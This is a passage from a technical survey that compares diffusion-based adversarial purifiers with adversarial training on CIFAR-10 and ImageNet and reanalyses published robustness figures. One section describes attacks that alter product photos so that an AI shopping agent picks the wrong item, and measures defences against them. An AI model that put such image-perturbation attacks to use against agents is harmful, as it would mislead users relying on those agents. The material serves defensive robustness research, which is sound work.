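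Li and colleagues ran transfer and query tests on their own purifier, also called ADBM, and present the results as evidence that it is practical. But they fine-tuned its diffusion model on pictures containing adversarial noise. They added Gaussian noise to these pictures and trained the network to remove both that noise and the adversarial perturbation, recovering the clean original. Even perfect scores for ADBM would therefore provide little evidence about whether training only on clean pictures protects against unseen attacks.

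### Approximate gradients

BPDA was for some years the standard adaptive attack on purifiers, because many of them contain long loops that are hard to differentiate. Blau and colleagues used it alongside a grey-box attack and a white-box attack with real gradients, all at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They compared their own diffusion purifier with ADP, an earlier purifier that adds noise once and then follows a deterministic path towards more probable images.

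| Accuracy (%) | Clean pictures | Grey-box | BPDA with EOT | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion purifier | 86.28 | 82.33 | 77.65 | 63.40 |
| ADP | 86.39 | 80.49 | 44.79 | 31.42 |

The purifiers differ by less than two points against the grey-box attack but by 32 against the white-box one, so they look equally good if only the first two columns are considered. The diffusion purifier can score lower than 63.40%. Blau and colleagues report 51.05% at the same budget in their comparison across attack types, where the attack also used EOT.

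BPDA results also depend on who runs the attack. Nie and colleagues list ADP at 70.01% under BPDA with EOT, while Blau and colleagues measured 44.79% at the same budget and with the same classifier architecture. They note that their ADP figures are lower than the published ones and that another group had found the same. DiffPure's 81.40% in Nie and colleagues' list may therefore depend as much on the attack's implementation as on the purifier.

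### Purifiers on web pages read by AI agents

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* gives the broadest recent comparison of attackers with and without knowledge of the defence. It tests an AI agent that has to pick a requested product from five on a web-shop page. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product to make the agent choose it. The attacker has a copy of the agent's model and may change each colour value by up to 64/255, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. A person can see the change but still recognise the product. Without a defence, at least one of eight prepared perturbations fooled the agent on 43 of 60 pages.

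Several of the defences use the same pretrained diffusion model and differ mainly in how much noise they add. The simplest uses one fixed level, 0.2 of the full diffusion process. DC-4 uses 0.4 where the agent's model concentrates its attention and 0.2 elsewhere, and DC-4+ raises the lower level to 0.3. SSNI estimates a suitable level from the input. DiffCAP adds noise until the image's features meet a stopping criterion. For comparison, the study includes JPEG compression and Gaussian noise without a denoiser.

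The next table gives the share of pages on which the agent still chose correctly. The unaware attacker's figure uses the worst of the eight perturbations for each page. The aware attacker starts from one of those perturbations and optimises it through the defence.

| Defence | Pages | Attacker unaware (%) | Attacker aware (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4+ | 60 | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| DC-4 | 60 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
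| Fixed noise level of 0.2 | 60 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Gaussian noise, 16/255 | 60 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0 | 30.0 |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The results against the unaware attacker include some of the best evidence for purification. DC was designed for perturbations of at most 8/255, and DC-4 keeps the original noise levels, but it withstood perturbations eight times larger. This attack was therefore unseen in tuning as well as in training. Against the perturbations hardened to survive web processing, DC-4 also scored 83.2% on 273 further pages with different products and 78.3% with a second model behind the agent.

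Clean training does not explain that success, because the same diffusion model also produced the poor scores of SSNI and DiffCAP. The amount of noise mattered far more. With a single fixed level, accuracy against the unaware attacker was 27.1% at a level of 0.025, 51.7% at 0.1, 85.0% at 0.2 and 88.3% at 0.3. At 0.4 it fell to 81.7%, and the purifier lowered the agent's accuracy on clean pages by 15.5 points. SSNI sets the noise level by measuring the perturbation, but its measurement did not distinguish the attacker's smooth, low-frequency changes from ordinary picture content, so it added too little noise. The defender therefore has to choose a noise level that suits the size of the attack, even when the attacker does not know about the purifier.

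An attacker who does not know which defence is in use can still prepare for defences in general. In a separate test of such an attacker on photographs containing text, accuracy was 66.9% with JPEG compression at quality 20 against perturbations built to survive qualities 60 to 95. Adding one perturbation built to survive qualities down to 10 lowered accuracy to 57.1%. None of the eight web-shop perturbations was built to survive a diffusion purifier, so the grey-box scores might fall if attackers began to expect one.

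Once the attacker knew the defence, JPEG and Gaussian noise lost most of their protection. DC-4 lost 30 points and the fixed-level purifier lost 34, while DC-4+ lost only 8. However, the 80.8% accuracy of DC-4+ is an upper bound from a fairly short attack of 60 steps, which averaged gradients over two noise draws at a time. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* also tests a longer attack, with 180 steps and a restart, on 20 pages. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.0% for the fixed-level purifier and from 97.5% to 95.0% for DC-4. This test did not include DC-4+, so nobody has shown that the attack behind the study's best result was long enough.

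Grey-box tests therefore support the claim that diffusion purifiers with enough noise can stop added perturbations of very different sizes when the attacker does not expect a purifier. This is valuable wherever attackers prepare their pictures on a public model and know nothing of the defence. An informed attacker can always use the uninformed attack too, so the grey-box score is only an upper limit on how well the purifier does against informed attackers. The score is also a poor guide to how purifiers compare. DC-4+ beat the fixed-level purifier by 4 points against the unaware attacker and by 30 against the aware one.

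A June 2026 survey found no published adaptive attack on the main diffusion-based text purifiers, which rewrite a passage before another model processes it. Their robustness against attackers who know about the rewriting is still unknown.

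## Developers' own tests across attack types

To learn whether a purifier withstands different kinds of attack, a tester has to give the attacker full knowledge of the defence and then change the threat model, whereas a grey-box test varies how much the attacker knows. Two groups that built diffusion purifiers published tests across threat models in 2022. Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with settings that Laidlaw and colleagues had designed for a broader form of adversarial training.

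### Perceptual adversarial training and its tests

Laidlaw and colleagues call their method perceptual adversarial training, or PAT. Ordinary adversarial training limits the attacker by a norm, whereas PAT limits how different the altered picture may look. No formula captures human vision exactly, so PAT uses a neural network as a stand-in. The network processes each picture x, and φ(x) gathers the normalised outputs of several of its layers into one long list of numbers. The distance between two pictures is then

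d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Researchers call this distance LPIPS, for learned perceptual image patch similarity. At each training step, the defender looks for the picture within a fixed LPIPS distance of the training image that raises the classifier's loss the most, and teaches the classifier to label it correctly. PAT-self measures the distance with the classifier being trained, while PAT-AlexNet uses a separate, older network. Unlike a purifier, PAT learns from adversarial examples, but none come from the attacks used to test it.

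Laidlaw and colleagues tested classifiers with a standard design, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 against four main attacks: AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 1, StAdv and ReColorAdv. They report union accuracy over all four attacks and an unseen mean, which is a network's average accuracy over the attacks it did not train on.

The published averages for unseen attacks appear to contain an arithmetic error. The network trained on L-infinity attacks scored 19.2%, 4.8% and 54.5% on the other three attacks. These scores average 26.2%, but the published figure is 19.6%, which is their sum divided by four instead of three. All the networks trained on a single attack show the same discrepancy. The next table gives both versions of the averages, in percent.

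| Training | Lowest single-attack accuracy | Unseen mean, published | Unseen mean, recalculated | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 4.8 | 19.6 | 26.2 | 1.0 |
| L2 | 7.8 | 25.3 | 33.6 | 4.0 |
| StAdv | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| ReColorAdv | 0.0 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| PAT-self | 30.2 | 45.6 | 45.6 | 21.9 |
| PAT-AlexNet | 28.7 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 27.8 |

The correction reduces PAT-AlexNet's lead over L2 training from 23 points to 15. On ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, PAT-self's lead falls from about 15 points to 7. PAT still generalises better than training on any single attack. This is clearest in the union figures, which the error does not affect. L2 training averages 33.6% accuracy on unseen attacks, but its accuracy would fall to 4.0% against an attacker free to choose the method.

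PAT's breadth depends heavily on the strength of the training attack. When Laidlaw and colleagues lowered the permitted LPIPS distance for PAT-self from 0.5 to 0.4, accuracy against StAdv fell from 46.4% to 10.3%, and union accuracy fell from 21.9% to 4.9%. Accuracy against L-infinity and L2 rose by about a point each. They explain their choice of distances by comparing them with the LPIPS distances of the test attacks, so the four attacks may have informed tuning even though they were unseen in training. The same reservation applies to DiffPure's timestep.

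### DiffPure's results

Nie and colleagues put DiffPure in front of a ResNet-50 trained on clean images and attacked the combination with three of the four methods, keeping t\* at 0.125. The table reproduces their full comparison, in percent. An asterisk marks results where a network faced the attack it had trained on. Adv. CRAIG and Adv. GRADMATCH come from *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021), in which Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie looked for more efficient ways to do adversarial training.

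| Defence | Clean pictures | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 1 | StAdv, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity training | 86.8 | 49.0\* | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| L2 training | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8\* | 7.8 |
| StAdv training | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9\* |
| PAT-self | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 |
| Adv. CRAIG | 83.2 | 40.0 | 33.9 | 49.6 |
| Adv. GRADMATCH | 83.1 | 39.2 | 34.1 | 48.9 |
| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

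At face value, these results match what advocates of purification would predict. One unchanged system, trained on no attacks, scored highest in every column, including the one for clean pictures.

Nie and colleagues report that DiffPure beat the best of the three methods designed for unseen attacks by 30 points for L-infinity, 36 for L2 and 5.4 for StAdv. The best of those methods was Adv. CRAIG for L-infinity and StAdv, and PAT-self for L2. DiffPure also beat the methods specialized for each attack type, when tested on that type, by 21.0, 23.1 and 1.1 points respectively.

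#### How strong the rivals were

DiffPure's large margins over the specialists are largely due to which specialists were chosen. Nie and colleagues also compare DiffPure with the best adversarially trained networks then available, using larger classifiers. Against L-infinity attacks of 8/255, the strongest of these networks without extra training data scored 65.24%, and DiffPure scored 70.64% with the same classifier design, WideResNet-28-10. That gap is 5.4 points, compared with 21 in the table above. Against L2 attacks of 0.5, the two were nearly equal, at 78.32% and 78.58%, and adversarial training was slightly ahead with a still larger classifier. These stronger networks may do just as badly against StAdv as the older ones, but the cross-threat table does not include them.

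DiffPure's lead on StAdv also depends on which rows Nie and colleagues included. They copied PAT-self from Laidlaw and colleagues but left out PAT-AlexNet, which scored 64.5% against StAdv, 9.5 points more than DiffPure. PAT-self is arguably the better choice, since PAT-AlexNet labelled only 71.6% of clean pictures correctly. Still, DiffPure did not have the best published score on StAdv, the only attack in the table that moves pixels. A network that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on StAdv at twice the usual budget also beat DiffPure, scoring 76.1% against StAdv at the usual budget, although it was almost defenceless against L-infinity and L2 attacks.

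DiffPure's robust accuracy was measured on 512 images, while the baseline figures came from other papers. At 55% accuracy, a sample of that size has a standard error of 2.2 points, so DiffPure's 1.1-point lead over StAdv training could easily be chance. Its 5.4-point lead over Adv. CRAIG is about two and a half standard errors, and is probably real if the attacks were equally strong.

To check the sample, Nie and colleagues reran other researchers' defences on it and compared the results with scores for the whole test set. Under L-infinity attacks, ten of eleven CIFAR-10 networks scored higher on the sample, and the average difference across all eleven was 1.2 points. Under L2 attacks there was no consistent difference. The sample may therefore raise DiffPure's L-infinity score by about a point, which is far smaller than the gap of 30 points.

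#### How strong the attacks were

The quality of the attacks is a more serious concern. For the two norm-bounded columns, Nie and colleagues ran both the standard AutoAttack and a version for random defences, which averages gradients over 20 runs, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. This is more careful than relying on one version, but a real attacker could use whichever version worked on each picture. Counting only the pictures classified correctly under both versions would have given the same accuracy or a lower one.

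Both versions depend on gradients from the adjoint method. Nie and colleagues checked its accuracy on a problem with a known answer. They assumed that the data followed a one-dimensional bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ₀², for which the exact derivative of the purified value with respect to the noisy one is

σ₀²√α / (1 − α + σ₀²α)

The numerical answer approached this value as the solver took smaller steps, which shows that the method is sound in principle. But the test problem has one variable and an exactly known score function, whereas DiffPure's score function is a large neural network with 3,072 inputs, and small errors could accumulate over more than a hundred steps. Nie and colleagues also report that steps ten times smaller barely changed DiffPure's robust accuracy. This is reassuring about the purifier, but it does not prove that the attacker had a good gradient, because a consistently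 poor gradient would also give a stable accuracy.

Nie and colleagues put less work into StAdv than into the other two attacks. They ran Laidlaw and colleagues' code with its default settings and added only averaging over 20 runs. In tests with a different classifier, accuracy against L-infinity attacks stopped falling once the attacker averaged 5 runs, but accuracy against StAdv kept falling until the attacker averaged 20. DiffPure's lowest score, 55.0%, therefore came from the attack they had developed least, and a displacement attack built for DiffPure might push accuracy well below that.

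Laidlaw and colleagues found that people noticed StAdv, the attack on which DiffPure scored lowest, less often than L-infinity attacks, which suggests that the low score does not simply reflect more visible changes. They showed people pairs of ImageNet-100 pictures, one original and one attacked, and asked whether the two were the same. People called 39% of pairs different for L-infinity attacks of 8/255 and 17% for StAdv at 0.05, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs. CIFAR-10 pictures are much smaller, so these percentages may not carry over to them.

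#### The missing colour attack

Nie and colleagues say they use the same evaluation settings as Laidlaw and colleagues, but their table leaves out ReColorAdv and the two most damaging attacks in the original study, which were limited by LPIPS distance.

The omission of ReColorAdv matters most, because Nie and colleagues concede that DiffPure cannot handle colour-related corruptions. Corruptions are accidental changes, and an attacker who searches for the worst recolouring should do at least as much damage. Laidlaw and Feizi limit how far ReColorAdv may move each colour, so the result looks like the same photograph in slightly different light. A denoiser trained on natural pictures is therefore unlikely to undo the change.

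The rival defences do comparatively well against ReColorAdv, the attack missing from DiffPure's comparison. L-infinity training scored 54.5%, L2 training 53.5% and PAT-self 71.0%, while an undefended network scored 0.4%. If the comparison had included ReColorAdv, DiffPure might not have come first on every attack.

#### What the union could have been

DiffPure's table doesn't report union accuracy either, although Laidlaw and colleagues had used it as one of their two summary measures. A rough range for union accuracy can be worked out from the published scores.

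DiffPure mislabelled 11.8% of clean pictures. An attacker can leave a picture as it is, so these pictures should count as failures under every attack. Each attack then broke some further pictures: 18.2% of the total for L-infinity, 17.3% for L2 and 33.2% for StAdv. If these were three entirely separate groups, 80.5% of all pictures would fail against an attacker who could choose among the methods. The union accuracy would be

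70.0 + 70.9 + 55.0 − 2 × 88.2 = 19.5%

If StAdv instead broke every picture that the other two attacks broke, the union accuracy would be 55.0%. The range is approximate because the clean score comes from the full test set and the other scores come from 512 pictures. DiffPure's randomness makes it less exact still, since the same picture can pass in one run and fail in the next.

PAT-self's union accuracy on the same three attacks must lie between 21.9%, its union accuracy on all four, and 30.2%, its lowest accuracy on any one of the three. This range overlaps DiffPure's, so the published figures do not strictly prove that DiffPure is better against an attacker who can choose among the three.

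DiffPure's union accuracy may well have been better than PAT-self's, if the individual scores are right. Nine of Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, including variants of PAT, had a union accuracy above 10%, and in each case it was between 46% and 97% of the lowest single-attack score. The same proportions would give DiffPure between 25% and 53%, mostly above PAT-self's. This is only a guess, because a purifier may fail on a different mix of pictures than an adversarially trained network does. Nie and colleagues used a fixed set of 512 pictures, so they could have measured union accuracy with little extra work by counting the pictures that DiffPure classified correctly under all three attacks.

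### Blau and colleagues' results

Blau and colleagues tested a purifier very similar to DiffPure. It adds noise up to step 140 of a process with about 1,000 steps, or roughly 0.14 on DiffPure's scale, and then removes the noise with a pretrained diffusion model. The main difference is that it denoises in 14 large steps, while DiffPure takes more than a hundred small ones. The intermediate results of 14 steps fit in memory, so an attacker can calculate the gradient directly, without the adjoint method, although the attack still needed eight graphics processors.

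The attacker used PGD with gradients averaged over repeated runs, at two L-infinity budgets and two L2 budgets. The competing models included two networks from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) and one trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. All scores are percentages on CIFAR-10.

| Defence and training budget | L-infinity, 8/255 | L-infinity, 16/255 | L2, 1 | L2, 2 | Average of all | Average of unseen |
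|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, L-infinity 8/255 | 54.23 | 19.20 | 32.34 | 4.99 | 27.69 | 18.84 |
| Standard adversarial training, L2 0.5 | 34.25 | 2.99 | 41.55 | 5.72 | 21.13 | 21.13 |
| TRADES, L-infinity 8/255 | 55.79 | 23.18 | 32.51 | 5.01 | 29.12 | 20.23 |
| Gowal and colleagues, L-infinity 8/255 | 66.35 | 34.81 | 41.87 | 9.62 | 38.16 | 28.77 |
| Gowal and colleagues, L2 0.5 | 47.08 | 13.12 | 52.71 | 14.85 | 31.94 | 31.94 |
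| PAT | 44.07 | 22.33 | 46.65 | 23.33 | 34.01 | 34.01 |
| Diffusion purifier | 51.05 | 37.76 | 50.75 | 19.23 | 39.70 | 39.70 |

The purifier had the highest average but came first in only one column, L-infinity at 16/255. All three networks trained on L-infinity attacks beat it at 8/255, the budget they had trained for, the best of them by 15 points. Gowal and colleagues' L2 network beat it by 2 points at an L2 budget of 1, and PAT beat it by 4 at a budget of 2. The purifier's advantage is its consistency, since apart from the gap at 8/255 it was never more than about 4 points behind the leader.

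The purifier leads PAT by 5.6 points, using a recalculated PAT average of 34.10% rather than the published 34.01%. Without the 16/255 column, the lead would be 2.3 points. The purifier also had the advantage of a larger classifier, a WideResNet-28-10 compared with PAT's ResNet-50.

The average over unseen attacks makes the purifier's lead over adversarial training look larger than it is. For a network trained on L-infinity attacks of 8/255, the average leaves out those attacks, on which the network scores best. The purifier's average includes them, and it also scores best on them. On the other three attacks, the purifier averages 35.91% and Gowal and colleagues' L-infinity network averages 28.77%, which reduces the lead from 11 points to 7. Over all four attacks, the lead is 1.5 points.

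Blau and colleagues also use "unseen" broadly. The networks trained on L2 attacks of 0.5 have identical figures in both average columns because L2 attacks of 1 or 2 count as unseen, although they differ from the training attacks only in size. The table therefore tests how well a defence copes with changes of size and norm, but not with displacement or recolouring.

When an attacker can choose the method, the relevant measure is union accuracy, the share of images a defence classifies correctly under every attack tested. It cannot exceed the defence's lowest score on any single attack. That limit is higher for PAT (22.33%) than for the purifier (19.23%, at an L2 budget of 2), which reverses their order. Blau and colleagues do not report union accuracy for either defence, so PAT's could still be lower than the purifier's.

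#### A second set of figures

In a supplementary test, Blau and colleagues attacked the same 14-step purifier on only the first 1,000 test pictures, and it did far better.

| Pictures tested | L-infinity, 8/255 | L-infinity, 16/255 | L2, 1 | L2, 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 51.05 | 37.76 | 50.75 | 19.23 | 39.70 |
| First 1,000 pictures | 61.54 | 43.66 | 63.64 | 43.56 | 53.10 |

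A sample of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance can't account for a 24-point difference at an L2 budget of 2. The attack settings probably differed, but Blau and colleagues give no explanation. The purifier's accuracy is 4 points below PAT's on one set of figures and 20 points above it on the other. The lower figures are safer to use, since measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

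Blau and colleagues also tested the purifier on CIFAR-10-C, a set of pictures with accidental damage such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. They lowered the noise from the 140 steps used against attacks to between 30 and 90, which they say the experiment required. With these settings, the purifier beat the other defences. Both networks stayed the same, so the defence needed retuning for a new kind of change but no retraining.

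### Why the two purifiers score so differently

Both studies tested L-infinity attacks of 8/255 and L2 attacks of 1, and DiffPure scored about 20 points higher than the other purifier on each. DiffPure scored 70.0% against the L-infinity attacks and 70.9% against the L2 attacks, while the other purifier scored 51.05% and 50.75%.

The choice of classifier explains little, since DiffPure's L-infinity score was nearly the same with a ResNet-50 (70.0%) as with the WideResNet-28-10 that Blau and colleagues used (70.64%, at a slightly lower noise setting). Sampling error accounts for a few points at most. The number of denoising steps doesn't seem to explain much either. When Blau and colleagues tested the full 140 steps on their 1,000 pictures, the average rose by only 1.7 points.

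Blau and colleagues used PGD, which is generally weaker than AutoAttack and seems to have been weaker here. Their PAT network scored 44.07% at 8/255 and 46.65% at an L2 budget of 1, while Laidlaw and colleagues' PAT-self scored 30.2% and 34.9% against AutoAttack. Networks with standard L-infinity training also scored higher against PGD, by 5 and 13 points. The two papers may not have tested the same trained networks, but the pattern suggests that even 51.05% overstates the purifier's robustness.

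The gradients are therefore the most likely cause. A weaker algorithm with directly calculated gradients was more effective than a stronger one that used the adjoint method. Li and colleagues' full-gradient attack, which brought DiffPure below 50%, fits this explanation.

Nie and colleagues therefore tested a better range of attacks, but their scores are less reliable. Their StAdv scores are the only evidence in either study that a purifier trained on clean pictures can withstand an attack that does not add to pixel values, and they come from one attack with default settings on 512 pictures. An undefended network scored 0.0% against the same attack in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, so DiffPure very probably offers some protection against attacks that displace pixels, though how much is uncertain.

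Blau and colleagues tested a narrower range of attacks, but their scores are more believable. Their purifier roughly matched standard adversarial training at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and did much better when that budget doubled. Neither of the system's networks was trained on attacks, but its accuracy still fell from 50.75% to 19.23% when the L2 budget doubled. PAT, which was trained on adversarial examples throughout, lost less, falling from 46.65% to 23.33%.

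## Re-evaluations with stronger attacks

DiffPure's published scores were upper limits, and four groups have since lowered most of them. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) attacked DiffPure as a baseline for their own defence. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) designed an attack for diffusion purifiers. Two other groups, Lee and Kim, and Li and colleagues, re-tested DiffPure before proposing purifiers meant to improve on it. Three of the four groups therefore stood to gain from a low DiffPure score. Such an incentive is less worrying with a low score than with a high one, because a perturbation that stays within the budget and fools the system is a real failure, whoever finds it.

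All four groups dropped the adjoint method and backpropagated directly through the denoising steps. Chen et al., Kang et al. and Li et al. saved memory by storing only the image after each step and recomputing the steps one at a time during the backward pass. Lee and Kim attacked a shortened purifier that removes the same total amount of noise in a fifth as many steps, then tested the resulting images on the full version.

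The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, with two sizes of classifier.

| Threat model | Tester | Attack | Pictures | Scoring rule | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients, 20 runs averaged | 512 | One purification | 70.64 | 71.29 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | Lee and Kim | PGD, 200 steps, shortened copy, 20 runs averaged | 512 | One purification, mean of five tests | 46.84 | 51.13 |
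| L-infinity, 8/255 | Kang and colleagues | DiffAttack, full gradients | Probably 64 or 128 | One purification | 46.88 | 45.31 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | Chen and colleagues | PGD, 200 steps, full gradients, 10 runs averaged | 512 | One purification | – | 44.53 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | Li and colleagues | PGD, 200 steps, full gradients, 20 runs averaged | 512 | One purification, mean of three tests | – | 45.83 |
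| L2, 0.5 | Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients, 20 runs averaged | 512 | One purification | 78.58 | 80.60 |
| L2, 0.5 | Lee and Kim | As above | 512 | As above | 79.45 | 82.97 |
| L2, 0.5 | Kang and colleagues | As above | Probably 64 or 128 | One purification | 64.06 | 70.31 |
| L2, 0.5 | Chen and colleagues | As above | 512 | One purification | – | 72.65 |
| StAdv, 0.05 | Nie and colleagues | Default StAdv, 20 runs averaged | 512 | One purification | 55.0 (with a ResNet-50) | – |
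| StAdv, 0.05 | Chen and colleagues | StAdv, 100 steps | 512 | One purification | – | 12.89 |

Judging from the scores, Kang and colleagues probably tested DiffAttack on only 64 or 128 pictures. All six of their CIFAR-10 results against DiffPure are whole multiples of 1/64, which would be very unlikely with 512 pictures, and some of their results for a similar purifier are multiples of 1/128. With samples that small, each score has a standard error of four to six percentage points.

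### L-infinity attacks

Most of the new L-infinity scores lie within three points of one another, and adding runs or attack steps barely changes the estimate. When Li and colleagues averaged 40 runs instead of 20, accuracy changed from 45.83% to 45.64%, and when they doubled the number of attack steps, it was 46.16%. They fault Chen and colleagues for using too few steps or runs and quote a score of 53.52% from the preprint. With half as many runs, the later conference version reports 44.53%, slightly below Li and colleagues' own figure.

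Lee and Kim's 51.13% for the larger classifier is the exception. Their shortened copy may be the reason, since it is an approximation that gets worse as its steps get larger. With the smaller classifier, accuracy under their attack was 46.84% with steps of 0.005, 50.12% with 0.01 and 62.93% with 0.025.

DiffAttack's second objective doesn't seem to have mattered much. Kang and colleagues have the attacker also push the partly denoised image at each stage away from the equally noisy image produced while noise was being added. This is supposed to supply a usable gradient even where the classifier's gradient has faded. Yet on the smaller classifier, the attack did no better than Lee and Kim's plain PGD. Kassis and colleagues argue that such additions disrupt the search.

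At 4/255, half the usual budget, DiffAttack reduced accuracy from 82.81% to 71.88% with the smaller classifier and from 81.25% to 75.00% with the larger one. On ImageNet, Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93% accuracy at 4/255 with a ResNet-50, and DiffAttack lowered this to 28.13%. Lee and Kim measured 38.71%, but they could run only 20 attack steps on ImageNet instead of 200.

DiffPure therefore still protects a classifier that would otherwise score zero, but it has lost its lead over adversarial training. Its reported lead of 5.4 points over the best comparable network becomes an 18-point deficit on Lee and Kim's figure.

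### Why the first scores were too high

With Lee and Kim's results, we can separate the effect of the gradient from that of the search algorithm. The next table uses the smaller classifier and the L-infinity budget of 8/255. The top left number is from Nie and colleagues, and the other three are from Lee and Kim.

| Gradient | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.64 | 74.38 |
| Through a shortened copy | 63.60 | 46.84 |

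Changing the algorithm alone achieved nothing, and changing the gradient alone took off seven points. Changing both took off 24. A good gradient evidently helps only an algorithm that can use it. (PGD also had 200 steps and AutoAttack 100, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

Lee and Kim ran a better test of the gradient's effect, using a version of DiffPure that denoises deterministically in ten steps. Ten steps fit in memory, so they could compute the exact gradient and compare it with the adjoint method on the same defence under the same attack. Accuracy was 70.47% when the attack used the adjoint method and 35.96% when it used the exact gradient.

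AutoAttack probably does poorly against random purifiers because it adjusts its step size according to how the loss has been improving. Li and colleagues suspect that the randomness disrupts this adjustment, since the loss can rise or fall by chance. Using full gradients for both attacks on a five-step version of DiffPure, they measured 62.70% accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.2% under PGD. Kassis and colleagues, however, report that with correct gradients AutoAttack does significantly better than the earlier attacks, even when each image is purified only once. The two findings may be compatible, since Kassis and colleagues average as many as 128 runs on CIFAR-10, which would remove much of the randomness.

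A shortage of random samples is a weaker explanation for the original scores, although the gradient is noisy. Chen and colleagues computed it ten times for each of 100 pictures and compared the directions. By their measure, DiffPure's gradients were more than 640 times as random as those of their own classifier. But Nie and colleagues had averaged 20 runs, the same number as Lee and Kim, and Li and colleagues found no difference between using 20 and 40. More samples could still help an attack that has a different flaw. Kassis and colleagues list several such flaws in earlier code, including a rounding error that makes the denoising steps in the backward pass differ slightly from those in the forward pass.

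Nobody ran these attacks at first because they require so much computation. For each image, Li and colleagues' attack on the original DiffPure takes 200 attack steps, each with 20 runs of 100 denoising steps, for a total of 400,000 passes through the diffusion model. Lee and Kim estimate that attacking even a purifier with 30 passes would take one data-centre GPU almost ten days.

Extra denoising steps increase the compute needed to attack DiffPure, but they do not necessarily make it more robust. Li and colleagues varied the number of steps in a version that adds no randomness while denoising, and accuracy under attack was 41.21% with 100 steps and 41.41% with one. With the original random denoising, accuracy under attack was higher with 100 steps (45.83%) than with ten (41.02%), although the ten-step version was also less accurate on clean pictures.

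### L2 attacks

The re-evaluations agree much less about L2 attacks. At a budget of 0.5, Lee and Kim could not improve on the original attack. Their PGD left accuracy at 79.45% with the smaller classifier, a point above Nie and colleagues' figure. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell eight points with the larger classifier, or five when they raised t\* from 0.1 to 0.125. Kang and colleagues found falls of 14.5 and 10.3 points with two classifiers. Their samples were probably small, but two falls that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

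If Kang and colleagues are right, Lee and Kim's L2 attack was too weak, possibly because its steps were too short. A PGD step under the L2 norm normally has a fixed length. Lee and Kim give a step size of 0.007, so 200 steps cover a distance of at most 1.4, which is 2.8 times the L2 budget. Under the L-infinity norm, the same steps could cover about 45 times the budget. Li and colleagues' L2 steps of 0.005 add up to 1, their whole budget. When the gradient keeps changing direction, much of the movement cancels out, and the attack may never reach the edge of the permitted set, where the most damaging images usually are.

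This is a conjecture, and one result counts against it. AutoAttack sets its step size automatically, yet it did slightly worse than PGD in Li and colleagues' L2 test, leaving accuracy at 63.87% compared with 60.8% for PGD at a budget of 1. It may have done worse for other reasons. Nobody has shown that the L2 scores have stopped falling, as the L-infinity scores have.

In their comparison across attack types, Nie and colleagues reported 70.9% robust accuracy against L2 attacks with a budget of 1. The result closest to a re-test is the 60.8% that Li and colleagues reported, but they used a different classifier and fewer denoising steps.

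### StAdv

The claim that DiffPure defends against unseen attack types rested on one result, its 55.0% accuracy against StAdv. Chen and colleagues measured an accuracy of 12.89% (66 of 512 images) at the same displacement limit of 0.05. The 42-point difference is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

Chen and colleagues used a different classifier, which might explain part of the difference. Their results for other defences make it unlikely that a looser version of the attack produced it. Their two networks trained on L-infinity attacks scored 4.88% and 2.93% against StAdv, while Laidlaw and colleagues had measured 4.8% for a network trained in that way. Two networks trained on L2 attacks scored just over 5%, compared with 7.8% earlier. Their attack was thus only slightly more effective against ordinary networks than the version in the original comparison, but much more effective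 against DiffPure. We would expect this pattern if the earlier attack had lacked a good gradient through the purifier.

The new figure comes from a single study, and Chen and colleagues list the same 12.89% for two different noise settings, so an independent repeat would be useful. Unless the 2023 attack contained a mistake, a repeat could only confirm the figure or lower the upper limit.

DiffPure keeps a small advantage here over networks trained on L-infinity or L2 attacks, but it is no longer close to perceptual adversarial training. In Chen and colleagues' test, perceptual adversarial training scored 39.65%, three times DiffPure's score, on an attack that neither method had trained on.

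### Other purifiers

DiffPure held up better than most related purifiers. The next table shows two sets of results. Lee and Kim used the smaller classifier and L-infinity attacks at 8/255, while Li and colleagues used the larger classifier and three threat models. ADP is the earlier score-based purifier that Blau and colleagues also tested. GDMP, the guided purifier, resembles DiffPure but keeps pulling the picture back towards the input during denoising to preserve its content. ScoreOpt adjusts a picture to make it more probable under a diffusion model.

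| Purifier | BPDA, Lee and Kim | Gradients through the purifier, Lee and Kim | L-infinity, 8/255, Li and colleagues | L1, 12, Li and colleagues | L2, 1, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45 | 46.84 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADP | 66.91 | 33.48 | 37.65 | 36.87 | 57.81 |
| Guided | 75.59 | 24.06 | 22.07 | 28.71 | 35.74 |
| ScoreOpt | – | – | 13.28 | 10.94 | 28.91 |

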